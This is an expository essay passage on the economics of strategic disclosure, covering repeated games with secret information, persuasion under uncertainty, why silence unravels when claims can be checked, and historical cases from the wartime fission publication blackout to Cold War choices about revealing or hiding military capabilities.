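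$$\text{cav}\,u(p) \;\le\; v_n(p) \;\le\; \text{cav}\,u(p) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *C* depends only on the payoffs. The last term is the most that player 1 can gain by exploiting the secret before player 2 works it out, and it shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer. The curve is the same one that solves the prosecutor's problem. In a long game the first few moves hardly affect the average payoff, so player 1 can use them purely as messages.

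Aumann and Maschler's first report, which Aumann (2025) reprinted as *Game Theoretic Aspects of Gradual Disarmament*, covers three cases. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) gives the payoffs for each. In each case, player 1 picks the top or bottom row, player 2 picks the left or right column, and the payoff is the amount player 1 wins from player 2. We assume the two games are equally likely.

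In the first case the secret is useless in the long run. Player 1 wins 1 at top left in the first game and at bottom right in the second, and every other payoff is 0. If player 1 uses the secret by playing top in the first game and bottom in the second, it can expect 1/2 in the opening round. But player 2 then knows which game they are playing and can hold player 1 to 0 in every later round. If player 1 ignores the secret, it can expect 1/4 in every round.

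In the second case, player 1 loses 1 on the same two squares instead of winning 1. Player 1 should now use the secret fully, playing bottom in the first game and top in the second to avoid the losing squares. Player 2 soon learns which game it is in but can't use that knowledge. Player 1 gets 0 a round, compared with −1/4 if it ignored the secret.

In the third case player 1 should use the secret only in part. One game is good for player 1 and the other is bad:

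$$\text{Strong: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{Weak: } \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If player 1 hides which game it is, the value is 0. If it always reveals the game, it gets 2/3 a round when strong and −2/3 when weak, which also averages 0. But cav *u*(1/2) is 1/6, and a simple plan achieves it. When weak, player 1 plays bottom in every round. When strong, it tosses a coin before the first round. On heads, it also plays bottom in every round. On tails, it plays top in the first round and then openly plays the strong game.

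A quarter of the time, player 2 sees top, knows that player 1 is strong, and gives up 2/3 a round. The rest of the time it sees bottom, and its belief that player 1 is strong falls to 1/3. If player 2 then played right, it would lose two units with probability 1/3 and win one unit with probability 2/3, for an average gain of zero. Player 1 therefore averages 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6 a round. If a strong player always showed its strength, playing bottom would prove weakness, and player 2 would take advantage.

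This is consistent with the one-shot result that telling a pure opponent the truth can't help. Player 1 gains by using its secret, but doing so also gives player 2 information that hurts player 1.

A single revelation is enough only if the secret never changes. If the state changes occasionally, as an arsenal does, player 2's knowledge goes out of date. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues show that player 1 should then alternate between periods of revealing nothing and periods of revealing something, and they give a procedure for finding when to switch. The problem is harder when both players have secrets, as is surely normal between two armed states. According to Sorin, the infinitely repeated game may then have no value, because the most that player 1 can guarantee itself is less than the lowest payoff to which player 2 can hold it.

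### Using intelligence without losing it

A codebreaker has a similar problem, because if the enemy's convoys keep getting ambushed, the enemy will change its cipher. In *Strategically Acting on Information*, Wang (2024) asks how often codebreakers should act on what they decode. The example comes from a scene in *The Imitation Game*, a film about the British team that broke the German Enigma cipher.

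In Wang's model, the codebreaker can act on an intercepted message, which earns 1, or pretend not to know, which earns 0. A success one round later is worth *δ* times as much as one now, so a codebreaker with *δ* close to 1 is very patient. The enemy keeps a running estimate of how often the codebreaker guesses its moves, and permanently changes the cipher once the estimate passes a threshold.

Suppose the enemy starts with an estimate of one in six, as if it had already seen one hit in six tries, and will change its cipher above one in three. A hit raises the estimate to 2/7, which is still safe. A second hit in a row raises it to 3/8, and the source is gone. If the codebreaker lets one message pass after the first hit, it can afford another hit, which brings the estimate to exactly 3/9, and then a final one. Passing up one hit now buys two later, which is worthwhile if $\delta + \delta^2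 > 1$. After that, each extra hit costs two misses, which is worthwhile only if $\delta^2 + \delta^3 > 1$. Wang's theorem then gives these plans:

| Patience | Best plan |
|---|---|
| *δ* below about 0.618 | Act twice and lose the source |
| *δ* between about 0.618 and 0.755 | Act, let one pass, act twice and lose the source |
| *δ* above about 0.755 | Act, let one pass, act, then act on every third message for ever |

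The middle row is the least obvious. A codebreaker there holds back once, although it has already decided to burn the source soon afterwards.

The enemy in this model counts hits but never looks for a pattern. Wang admits that two misses followed by a hit, repeated for months, would look odd to a real intelligence service. Every message in the model is also worth the same, whereas a real codebreaker would save its hits for the most important convoys. If other people had found the same flaw, waiting would be even riskier, because one of them might use it first. Aumann and Maschler's player 2, at the opposite extreme, knows player 1's rule and draws every possible inference from it. Most real enemies probably fall between the two.

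### When the recipient is unknown

The prosecutor knows that the judge starts at 30% and convicts at 50%. Against a rival, a discloser may be wrong about either number.

Start with a recipient whose prior is known but different. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, assume that both sides agree on how likely each message is in each state and disagree only about the states themselves. The discloser can then work out the recipient's posterior from its own. If $p^D_\theta$ and $p^R_\theta$ are the discloser's and recipient's priors for state *θ*, and $q^D_\theta$ and $q^R_\theta$ their posteriors, then

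$$q^R_\theta = \frac{q^D_\theta\, r_\theta}{\sum_{\theta'} q^D_{\theta'}\, r_{\theta'}}, \qquad r_\theta = \frac{p^R_\theta}{p^D_\theta}$$

With two states, this means that a recipient who starts with half the discloser's odds on a claim will still have half the discloser's odds, whatever the evidence.

A discloser can exploit this kind of disagreement. Alonso and Câmara imagine a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project. The project's benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects. The politician openly doubts the project and gives the three values probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%. The bureaucrat is enthusiastic and gives them 10%, 40% and 50%, so his effort starts at 1.7. The politician expects a test that reveals the exact benefit to cut his effort to 1.1 on average. But she can order a test that shows only whether the benefit is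 1.5. Effort falls to 1.5 if it is and rises to 1.83 if it isn't, because the bureaucrat then thinks the benefit is probably 2. The politician thinks the rise is 90% likely, so she expects an average effort of 1.8.

Calculated with the bureaucrat's own prior, his average belief stays at 1.7, as Bayes' rule requires. It changes only when calculated with the politician's prior. Alonso and Câmara prove that such a test exists for almost every pair of different priors if there are at least three states and the recipient's action equals its expectation of the state, even when the discloser's only aim is to make the recipient worse off. The rule against informing a pure opponent fails here because one of its conditions was a shared prior. However, the gain depends on the accuracy of the discloser's own prior. If the bureaucrat's probabilities are the accurate ones, the test achieves nothing on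 average.

Suppose the discloser doesn't know what it takes to convince the recipient. With probability *q*, the judge convicts if she is at least 50% sure of guilt, and otherwise she requires 75%. An investigation aimed at the lenient judge yields a conviction rate of 0.6*q*. One aimed at the strict judge persuades both types but convicts fewer innocent defendants, so its conviction rate is 40%. The prosecutor should aim at the strict judge unless he is at least two-thirds sure of facing the lenient one. He finds the best investigation by averaging $\hat v$ over the types and taking the concavification as before.

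If the sender can't put probabilities on the recipient's types, he might choose the signal with the best worst case, or the one with the smallest **regret**, meaning the shortfall from what he could have earned had he known the type. Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026) show in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* that, for almost all problems, a tiny amount of ignorance about the recipient's preferences does only tiny damage. The prosecutor, for instance, can aim slightly above 50% and lose very little.

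Their counterexample involves a job candidate who is equally likely to be qualified or not. She values a long contract at 1 and a short one at 0.1. If she is qualified, the employer is almost indifferent between the two contracts. If he very slightly prefers the long one, full disclosure gives her an expected payoff of 0.5. If he very slightly prefers the short one, he won't offer her a long contract whatever evidence she shows him, and her expected payoff falls below 0.1.

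The choice of signal also depends on whether the candidate judges it by its worst case or by regret. The signal with the best worst case makes the employer 75% sure of her, just enough for a short contract, as often as possible. It raises her payoff from 0.05 to about 0.07 if the long contract was never available, but gives up at least 0.4 if it was. Judging by regret includes that loss, which is a reason to avoid the cautious signal.

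A discloser can also limit its regret when it knows little about the recipient. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) considers a recipient who can only say yes or no. If the discloser knows nothing about the recipient's preferences, no signal performs well against every type. If it knows only how the recipient ranks the states, it can keep its regret to at most 1/*e*, or about 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

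The recipient may also have other sources of information, which can easily undo the prosecutor's best signal. Suppose that after a "guilty" result, a witness with a 1% chance of proving guilt comes forward. If the witness proves nothing, the judge's belief slips from 50% to 49.5%, and she acquits. Convictions fall from 60% to 0.6%. In *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best*, Dworczak and Pavan (2022) propose that a discloser first find all the signals that do best when outside information is as unfavorable as possible, then choose the one that does best under the discloser's own expectations. For the prosecutor, this means telling the whole truth, which secures a 30% conviction rate whatever any witness says. A discloser facing a rival with a good intelligence service has the same reason to keep its messages simple and accurate.

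In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025), the discloser narrows its uncertainty about a recipient's prior by looking at what similar recipients did before and working out which priors could explain it. It then plans for whichever of those priors is least favourable to it.

A discloser that meets many recipients can learn as it goes. Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion*, study one that faces a recipient of unknown type in each of *T* rounds and sees only what the recipient does. An adversary picks the types from a known list. Let $U(\phi, k)$ be the discloser's expected payoff from signal $\phi$ against type *k*. Regret over all the rounds is the gap between the best single signal in hindsight and the signals the discloser actually used:

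$$R_T = \max_{\phi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} U(\phi, k_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\,[U(\phi_t, k_t)]$$

One method's regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, and no method can achieve a slower rate of growth. With 100 times as many rounds, total regret is about 10 times as large, so average regret per round falls to about a tenth. The method may need an impractical amount of computing. A faster version lets each recipient choose from a menu of signals, and the choice reveals the recipient's type.

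How fast a discloser can learn depends on what it already knows. *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (2024) shows that when the discloser knows neither the prior nor the recipient's preferences, regret on some problems must grow exponentially with the number of states. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) studies recipients who consult a source that the discloser can't see. The discloser varies its own signal and uses abrupt changes in the recipients' behaviour to infer what information they get from the source. Regret then grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. *Learning How to Strategically Disclose Information* (Velicheti, Bastopcu and colleagues, 2024) achieves regret of order log *T* in a setting where more informative signals carry a larger penalty, provided the discloser learns each recipient's type after the round.

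These guarantees are weaker against a real opponent than the word "adversary" suggests. In Bernasconi and colleagues' model, the adversary fixes the sequence of recipient types in advance and doesn't react to what the discloser tries. Each recipient does what is best for it in the current round. A rival that expected to meet the discloser again could pretend to be unconvinced for a while so that the discloser would reveal more next time. The discloser also has to be able to recover from its mistakes. A city that announces the wrong patrol level can correct it the following week, but a navy that publishes real trial results to see how a rival reacts can't take them back.

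## What silence reveals when statements can be checked

How much a recipient learns from a discloser without commitment depends largely on whether the recipient can check what it hears.

### When nobody can check

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much cheap talk can convey. In their standard example, the state is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The recipient wants its action to match the state, and the discloser wants an action that is higher by a fixed amount *b*. The recipient can't trust an exact report, because the discloser would exaggerate, but it can sometimes trust a rough one.

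Suppose *b* is 0.1. In the most informative equilibrium, the discloser says "low" when the state is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The recipient responds with the midpoint of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A discloser who sees exactly 0.3 would like an action of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. At any other state, it prefers the response to the true message, so it never gains by lying.

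The largest number of messages that can work is the largest whole number *N* for which

$$2N(N-1)\,b < 1$$

The further apart the two sides' interests are, the coarser the message has to be. A bias of 0.01 allows seven messages, a bias of 0.05 allows three, and a bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, which conveys no information.

### Why silence unravels

If the recipient can check every statement, it only has to worry about what the discloser leaves out. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that this can force a discloser to reveal everything, even if no law requires it.

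Suppose an auditor grades each company's software security from 1 to 5, with each grade equally likely. A company can publish its certificate or keep quiet, and customers know that it has one. They pay in proportion to the grade they expect. If no company published, customers would assume the average grade of 3, so companies with a 4 or a 5 would gain by publishing. Customers would then lower their estimate of the companies that stayed quiet.

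| Grades still silent | What customers assume | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 only | 1 | Nobody |

Economists call this **unravelling**. Everybody can work through the table in advance, so it doesn't have to happen one step at a time. In equilibrium, every company with a 2 or better publishes, and customers take silence to mean a 1.

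Vague statements don't help either. A company could truthfully announce that its grade is "at least 3", but customers would ask why it hadn't said "at least 4" and would treat it as a 3. A sceptical recipient assumes the sender is the worst type that could truthfully have made the statement, and in this equilibrium the assumption is correct.

The "worst" type is the one the discloser least wants the recipient to think it is. A company wants customers to think its software is secure, so silence suggests that it isn't. A government hiding a new weapon wants its rivals to think it has none, so silence where they expected a denial suggests that it has one.

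### What stops the unravelling

Real disclosure is much less complete than this. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) point out in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* that many restaurants didn't post their hygiene grades until they had to, and that many universities advertised only the rankings in which they did well.

One explanation is that disclosure is costly. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) restates a result from the early 1980s that a cost of disclosing rules out full disclosure. Suppose grades are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and publishing costs a company the equivalent of 10 points. Companies below 20 then keep quiet. Customers assume that a silent company has a 10, the average for that group, so a company with exactly 20 gains 10 points by publishing, just enough to cover the cost.

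Against a hostile recipient, the loss from disclosure is often a capability effect, and it tends to grow with the value of what the discloser has. Suppose a navy wants its rival to think highly of its sensor, whose quality lies between 0 and 100. Proving the sensor's quality lets the rival copy enough of it that the navy loses 60% of the sensor's value. If navies with sensors of every quality stay silent, the rival assumes a quality of 50. Even a navy with a perfect sensor would keep only 40 by proving its quality, so it stays silent too. If copying took away only 40%, that navy would keep 60 by proving its quality, and the silence would start to unravel. With a 60% loss, there is also a second equilibrium, in which the rival takes silence as proof of a useless sensor and every navy with a better one proves its quality. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what the rival expects.

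Unravelling also fails when the discloser may have nothing to report. Go back to the five grades and suppose customers think there is only a 50% chance that the company has had an audit. A company can prove its grade but can't prove that it has none. Companies with a 1 or a 2 now hide among those that were never audited, and customers assume that a silent company has an average grade of

$$\frac{0.5 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2}{0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1} \approx 2.57$$

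A company with a 3 still publishes. If customers are 90% sure that an audit took place, silence is worth only 1.71 and a company with a 2 publishes too. A discloser that expects to prefer silence later therefore has a reason not to find out, or at least not to let anyone know that it has looked.

*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) studies a case in which this doubt never goes away. A new hedge fund trades its own money before it approaches investors, who don't know when the trading began. The manager can leave out the early weeks and show only a better recent stretch, so investors can never rule out bad weeks before the record they see. Yet in equilibrium he sometimes shows early losses that he could have left out. If every fund with a losing record showed nothing, investors would think so poorly of a fund that showed nothing that one with slightly more bad weeks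 than good would do better to show its full record.

So far, the discloser has wanted the recipient to believe that the grade is as high as possible. Some disclosers would rather leave the recipient unsure, because the recipient would exploit exact knowledge. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a buyer facing a monopolist. If the buyer proves exactly how much the product is worth to her, the seller charges that amount.

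The same reasoning applies to a ransomware gang that has locked a victim's files. Suppose the gang knows only that the files are worth between $0 and $100,000 to the victim, with all values equally likely, and that the victim will pay any demand up to that value. The gang's best demand is $50,000, which half of all victims pay. Now suppose victims can prove facts about the value of their files. Victims whose files are worth less than $50,000 prove only that, and the gang lowers its demand to $25,000 for them. Half of these victims now pay and get their files back, so the gang also collects more. Victims with more valuable files stay silent and still face a demand of $50,000.

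No victim gains by saying more. If one proved that its files were worth between $30,000 and $35,000, the gang could assume the top of the range and demand $35,000. The same sceptical reading that forced the software companies to publish therefore discourages the victims from being precise.

Ali and colleagues prove that a discloser can come as close as it likes to any result it could have reached with commitment, provided that it never gains by revealing its exact type, that every message has a worst-case type, like the $35,000 victim, and that types vary continuously. Such a discloser hardly needs the binding promise that the prosecutor depended on. But the game has many equilibria, and in the paper's insurance example, some leave customers worse off than if they had no way to disclose their medical risks. People who are free to show a test result may find that they have to show it. The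 US Congress had a related worry in 2008, when it stopped health insurers from basing contracts on genetic tests.

The last exception is a recipient who doesn't know the question exists, and so can't be suspicious when the answer is missing. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness*, build on an earlier proof of this point. In their model, a government buys something new, such as a weapon system, from a contractor who knows more about what production might cost.

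If the government hasn't thought of some unusually cheap way to produce the weapon, no contractor mentions it. A contractor who uses the cheap method is happy with the government's usual terms, and the others stay quiet because they would look expensive by comparison. If the government has overlooked unusually high costs, a contractor who faces them speaks up, because otherwise the terms wouldn't cover his expenses. The government learns that such costs exist, and it also learns something about the contractor from his decision to mention them. A discloser facing an unaware rival has to be careful even with denials, because a statement like "We have no programme to build such a device" may be the first the rival has heard of the device.

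### How sceptical people are

Unravelling depends on recipients suspecting the worst when a discloser stays silent. Jin and colleagues tested whether recipients do this, with 324 people at Harvard Business School, most of them undergraduates. They played 45 rounds in randomly matched pairs. In each round, a computer showed the discloser a number from 1 to 5, and the discloser either reported it truthfully or sent nothing. The recipient then guessed the number. Recipients earned more for accurate guesses and disclosers earned more for high ones, so in theory everyone with a 2 or more should report it.

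Disclosers reported a 4 or a 5 more than 90% of the time and a 3 more than 80% of the time, but they reported a 2 only 44.5% of the time and a 1 only 11% of the time. When players got no feedback between rounds, the average guess after silence was about 2.25, so a discloser with a 2 usually did better by sending nothing. Disclosers' own estimates of the average guess were close to the true figure.

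Recipients should have guessed lower, though not as low as 1, because some of the silent disclosers had a 2 or a 3. Multiplying the stakes by ten didn't reduce their mistakes, but telling players the hidden number after every round did. The average guess after silence then fell to 1.90, low enough that disclosers with a 2 did better by reporting it than by staying silent. Over the last 15 rounds, recipients hardly overestimated.

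Even after taking turns in both roles, people who skilfully hid their own low numbers still gave silent partners too much credit. Jin and colleagues estimated how naive each person was and found that most were close to one extreme or the other. An average guess of 2.25 therefore doesn't describe a typical recipient, and a discloser who relies on it against a single rival risks misjudging how that rival will interpret silence.

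Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, tried to make silence more conspicuous by giving each discloser two numbers instead of one. A recipient who sees only one of the two might wonder why the other was withheld. Disclosers expected this suspicion, so they reported 33.4% of their 1s and 2s, compared with 16.5% when they had only one number. But recipients became no more suspicious. In both versions, they guessed close to 3 after silence, as if the number were missing by chance.

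Outside information can make silence more attractive. In Chen and Jin's *When Public Signals Backfire* (2026), partly naive recipients see a public signal related to the discloser's private number. The better the signal looked in the experiment, the less disclosers revealed and the higher recipients guessed when they heard nothing. Suppose recipients would normally guess 2.2 after silence, but a flattering press report raises their guess to 3.2. A discloser with a 3 would then stop reporting it. Recipients can end up knowing less than if they had never read the press report. The loss is greatest when the public signal is moderately reliable, because people then pay attention to it even though it is a poor substitute for the missing disclosure.

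An intelligence service should be more suspicious than a student playing for about $27. But quick, repeated feedback corrected the students, while an intelligence service may wait years to find out what a rival is hiding. A discloser who doesn't know its recipient should plan for a sceptical one, because underestimating a recipient's scepticism usually does more harm than overestimating it.

### The papers that stopped appearing

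In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a 29-year-old Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, came across recent foreign scientific journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, an anniversary profile, he noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet research on a bomb.

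Weart (1976) explains in *Scientists with a secret* how the gap came about. In early 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade American and French colleagues to stop publishing on fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused, and its paper that April prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. American journals went on printing fission research for another year. In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published a step toward plutonium, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to his committee first, and within weeks he had stopped all the sensitive ones.

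The withheld papers would have had a large capability effect. One result, which Szilard had already kept out of print, showed that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and is therefore suitable for a reactor. German scientists measured the absorption wrongly later in 1940, gave up on carbon, and spent the war short of the rare form of hydrogen they tried to use instead. Another paper predicted that reactors could make plutonium, which was used in the Nagasaki bomb.

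The silence also revealed information. Suppose a reader in Flyorov's position starts with a 10% belief in a secret American project. The reader thinks there is a 90% chance that the papers would disappear if the project exists, and a 15% chance that they would disappear if it doesn't, because the war has moved physicists to other work. Seeing that the papers have disappeared then raises the belief to 0.09/0.225, or 40%. It could rise this far only because Americans had published so much before. Flyorov also knew enough about fission to notice what was missing, which a reader who had never thought about a uranium bomb would have overlooked.

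The letter may have made little difference. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov*. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies* says that Soviet intelligence had already been reporting on the British and American work since shortly after the German invasion of June 1941. Flyorov's case is good evidence that an expert can interpret a silence correctly, but it does little to show that the silence gave away the Americans' secret. Breit's committee was probably right to withhold the papers, given what the Germans might have done with the carbon result.

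### Keeping quiet before there is anything to hide

Szilard had wanted to start much earlier. In 1935, before anyone had discovered fission, he proposed that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. He predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

Starting early also makes silence less informative. By Bayes' rule, a recipient learns nothing from silence if it is equally likely whether or not there is something to hide. Suppose readers know that a laboratory has finished 100 papers and that 10 of them are dangerous, but not which 10.

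| What the laboratory withholds | Papers withheld | Chance that a withheld paper is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Only the dangerous papers | 10 | 100% |
| Those and 30 harmless ones chosen at random | 40 | 25% |
| Everything | 100 | 10% |

The second rule hides the dangerous papers fairly well but also withholds 30 harmless ones. The third reveals nothing, though few laboratories could sustain it for long. Delaying every paper by a fixed period is a less demanding version, provided the delay outlasts the danger.

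Any such rule is under the same pressure that made the software companies publish. The author of a harmless paper wants to show that it is harmless. If the laboratory makes an exception for her, the remaining withheld papers look a little more dangerous, and the next author has a stronger case for an exception. An official who replies "no comment" when the true answer is yes also has to say it when the answer is no, even when a denial would be convenient. A discloser with good news may also withhold it, because publishing now would make later silence harder to explain.

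The people who lose out under the rule therefore need a reason to follow it. Under Szilard's 1939 scheme, physicists would still have sent their papers to journals, which would have recorded who was first and delayed printing. Szilard later suggested extra pay for young physicists who were not yet established. Breit told editors that he expected the withheld papers to appear eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

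A discloser who already has a secret can still choose when to go silent and on how many subjects. When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission and on anything else remotely military. Everyone could see why, so their silence revealed little about uranium. The Americans revealed more because they stopped while still at peace, and on only one subject. The timing of an announcement can reveal as much. If the NSA had updated its list of algorithms every December, Valsorda would have learned less from the mere arrival of the 2026 edition, though he could still have compared it with the previous year's. An AI laboratory that has always published its warnings will likewise reveal something if it suddenly withholds one.

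## Showing or hiding strength and intentions

A country that has secretly built a new weapon can show it to its rivals or keep it hidden. Rivals that see the weapon may decide not to start a war, but they can also prepare defenses against the weapon. If the country keeps it hidden, it can surprise its rivals in a war, but the weapon won't deter them from starting one.

Deciding whether to show or hide a capability is hardest when it may stop working once an enemy knows about it. Green and Long (2017) call such capabilities **clandestine** in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*. A tank can still fight after the enemy has seen it, but an enemy that learns how a planned cyberattack would disable its missiles can fix the flaw the attack relies on. The paper's title refers to *Dr. Strangelove*, a film in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on Earth after any nuclear attack.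 An American general attacks before Moscow has announced the machine, so it cannot deter him.

If a country announced that it could disable the missiles but gave no details, this would be cheap talk, and its rival would have little reason to believe it. Proof is more convincing but usually gives the rival information it can use.

### When showing strength pays

Suppose a country has a 30% chance of having a secret defence against its neighbour's missiles. The neighbour gains 4 from attacking if the country has no defence and loses 6 if it has one. The neighbour can't tell which is true, so it expects to gain 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 from an attack, and it attacks. The country loses 10 from the attack if it has no defence and 2 if it has one.

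A country with the defence can prove it. The neighbour then looks for a countermeasure and finds one with probability *r*. If it succeeds, it attacks and the country loses 10. Otherwise it stays at home and the country loses nothing. Revealing the defence therefore beats concealing it if

$$10r < 2, \quad \text{that is,} \quad r < 0.2$$

If only some neighbours would ever attack, both sides of this comparison shrink in the same proportion, so the threshold stays at 20%.

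The country can take a bigger risk if it might have a second secret defence that the countermeasure doesn't affect. If the chance of this is one in four, a neighbour with the countermeasure still expects to gain from attacking, but the country's expected loss falls from 10 to 8, and the threshold for *r* rises to 25%. If the chance is above 40%, even a neighbour with the countermeasure won't attack, so the country should reveal the first defence whatever the value of *r*.

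If the neighbour already thought there was more than a 40% chance that the first defence existed, it would stay at home without any disclosure, and the country could keep its secret. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) similarly argues that a state's reputation for hiding weapons and later revealing them may make rivals cautious about what else it has. But keeping quiet works only if countries with the defence usually do so, since silence would otherwise suggest weakness.

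### Which secrets governments reveal

Green and Long (2019), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that a long peacetime rivalry can give a state reason to reveal clandestine capabilities. Earlier scholars mostly thought states had little reason to do so. Green and Long expect a state to reveal a capability when it could find a substitute and when it doubts that its rival could respond effectively. In the example above, these conditions correspond to the chance of a second defence and the value of *r*.

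Green and Long illustrate the extremes with two Cold War cases. One is CANOPY WING, a programme that, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military communications, including those that controlled nuclear weapons. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so the United States kept it secret.

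In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration published intercepted voice messages from Soviet air defence to show that Moscow was lying about it. This revealed that the Americans were listening, but the United States had other sources. To prevent further interception, the Soviets would have needed expensive new procedures and encryption, and their air defence forces were likely to resist the change. Because the disclosure was meant to embarrass Moscow, it is only indirect evidence about deterrence.

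Submarines are the main case. During the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles, and kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would build quieter ones. A spy ring then gave the secret away, and the Americans needed years to recover part of the lost advantage. *Conceal or Reveal?* follows antisubmarine warfare through the Cold War and finds that it fits both predictions. However, this is one rivalry, and an adversary's ability to respond is easier to judge in hindsight.

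Other countries may also learn from a disclosure aimed at one rival, and the technology may spread. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate this risk in *Correspondence*.

A state can sometimes reveal what a weapon does without revealing how. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests that a navy might show that it can hit ships at a certain distance while hiding the technical details of its missiles and sensors. In the terms used earlier, the navy would be seeking the belief effect without the capability effect. The United States apparently managed this with stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar. Green and Long describe how the United States let the Soviets learn that stealth worked while feeding them false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. It is much harder to establish whether the partial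 disclosure deterred anything.

Secrecy can also make a weapon less useful in war. Mahnken gives the example of the *mitrailleuse*, an early machine gun that France developed in the 1860s. The army kept the gun so secret that it had little chance to work out how to use it, and the gun made almost no difference in the Franco-Prussian War.

### Pretending to be weak

In late 1950 American-led forces were advancing through North Korea, and China wanted to stop them. China warned them through propaganda and diplomatic messages but made no visible preparations for a major war. American officials concluded that China wasn't serious. But China had secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, over four times as many as the American command estimated. When the Americans launched what they hoped would be a final offensive that November, these troops defeated it.

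*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) uses a model to explain why China, if it wanted to deter the Americans, hid the army that might have done so. In the model, a strong country wants to look strong while it bargains but weak if the bargaining fails.

In a simple example, a challenger demands a share of a territory worth 100, and its opponent either accepts or fights for all of it. Each side spends 5 if they go to war. Before fighting, the opponent can spend another 10 to mobilise more troops.

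| Challenger | Chance of winning if the opponent hasn't mobilised | Chance of winning if it has |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 50% |
| Weak | 20% | 14% |

The opponent benefits from mobilising only if it believes the chance that the challenger is strong is more than one in six. If the opponent initially puts this chance at 25%, there is an equilibrium in which a weak challenger always demands 35, while a strong one demands 65 40% of the time and 35 otherwise. A demand of 35 then lowers the opponent's estimate to exactly one in six, so the opponent doesn't mobilise.

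| Strong challenger's demand | If the opponent accepts | If the opponent fights | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 65 (10% chance) | 45, against mobilised troops (90% chance) | 47 |
| 35 | 35 (70% chance) | 75, against unprepared troops (30% chance) | 47 |

A strong challenger that feigns weakness gives up a better deal for a lower risk of war and the advantage of surprise if war comes. Slantchev finds that, counterintuitively, it feigns weakness less often when surprise is worth more. If its chance of beating unprepared troops rises from 80% to 90%, it feigns weakness 40% of the time instead of 60%. Because the opponent has more to fear from being unprepared, it mobilises on weaker suspicion, so the challenger can't feign weakness as often without prompting the opponent to mobilise.

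The sceptical reading of silence described earlier is unreliable when a strong actor may want to look weak. American officials applied that reading in 1950, reasoning that a determined China would have shown its strength. The case fits Slantchev's model, but historians disagree about China's aims. If its leaders wanted a war, as some believe, they had no reason to deter one, and their secrecy needs no special explanation.

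### Making a rival spend

A state may also reveal a weapon to make its rival spend money on a response. In the missile example, suppose the neighbour diverts money from other weapons to search for a countermeasure, and that this is worth 1 to the country. The loss from revealing the defence is then 10*r* − 1, so revealing it is worthwhile whenever *r* is below 30% instead of 20%.

Mahnken lists five things to consider before revealing a weapon:

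- how much it matters to the rival
- how the rival's bureaucracy is likely to react
- how quickly the rival could counter it
- how much effort that would take
- how soon the discloser could make its next move

A weapon should stay secret if a rival can counter it cheaply, but may be worth showing if countering it would be slow and very expensive.

His main example is American bombers. The United States developed the B-1, which could fly under Soviet radar, largely in the open, but partly concealed its stealth programme. In 1980, partly to answer criticism for cancelling an earlier version of the B-1, the defence secretary announced that the country was working on stealth. But the Pentagon didn't unveil the F-117, the first stealth aircraft to enter service, until 1988, five years after it became operational.

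Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger claimed in 1987 that the ability of American bombers to enter Soviet airspace had forced Moscow to invest over $120 billion in air defence. The Soviet Union did spend heavily, but it had been doing so for decades. From 1945 to the early 1960s it spent more on air defence than on nuclear weapons, so it is hard to say how much of the later spending was due to anything the Americans revealed.

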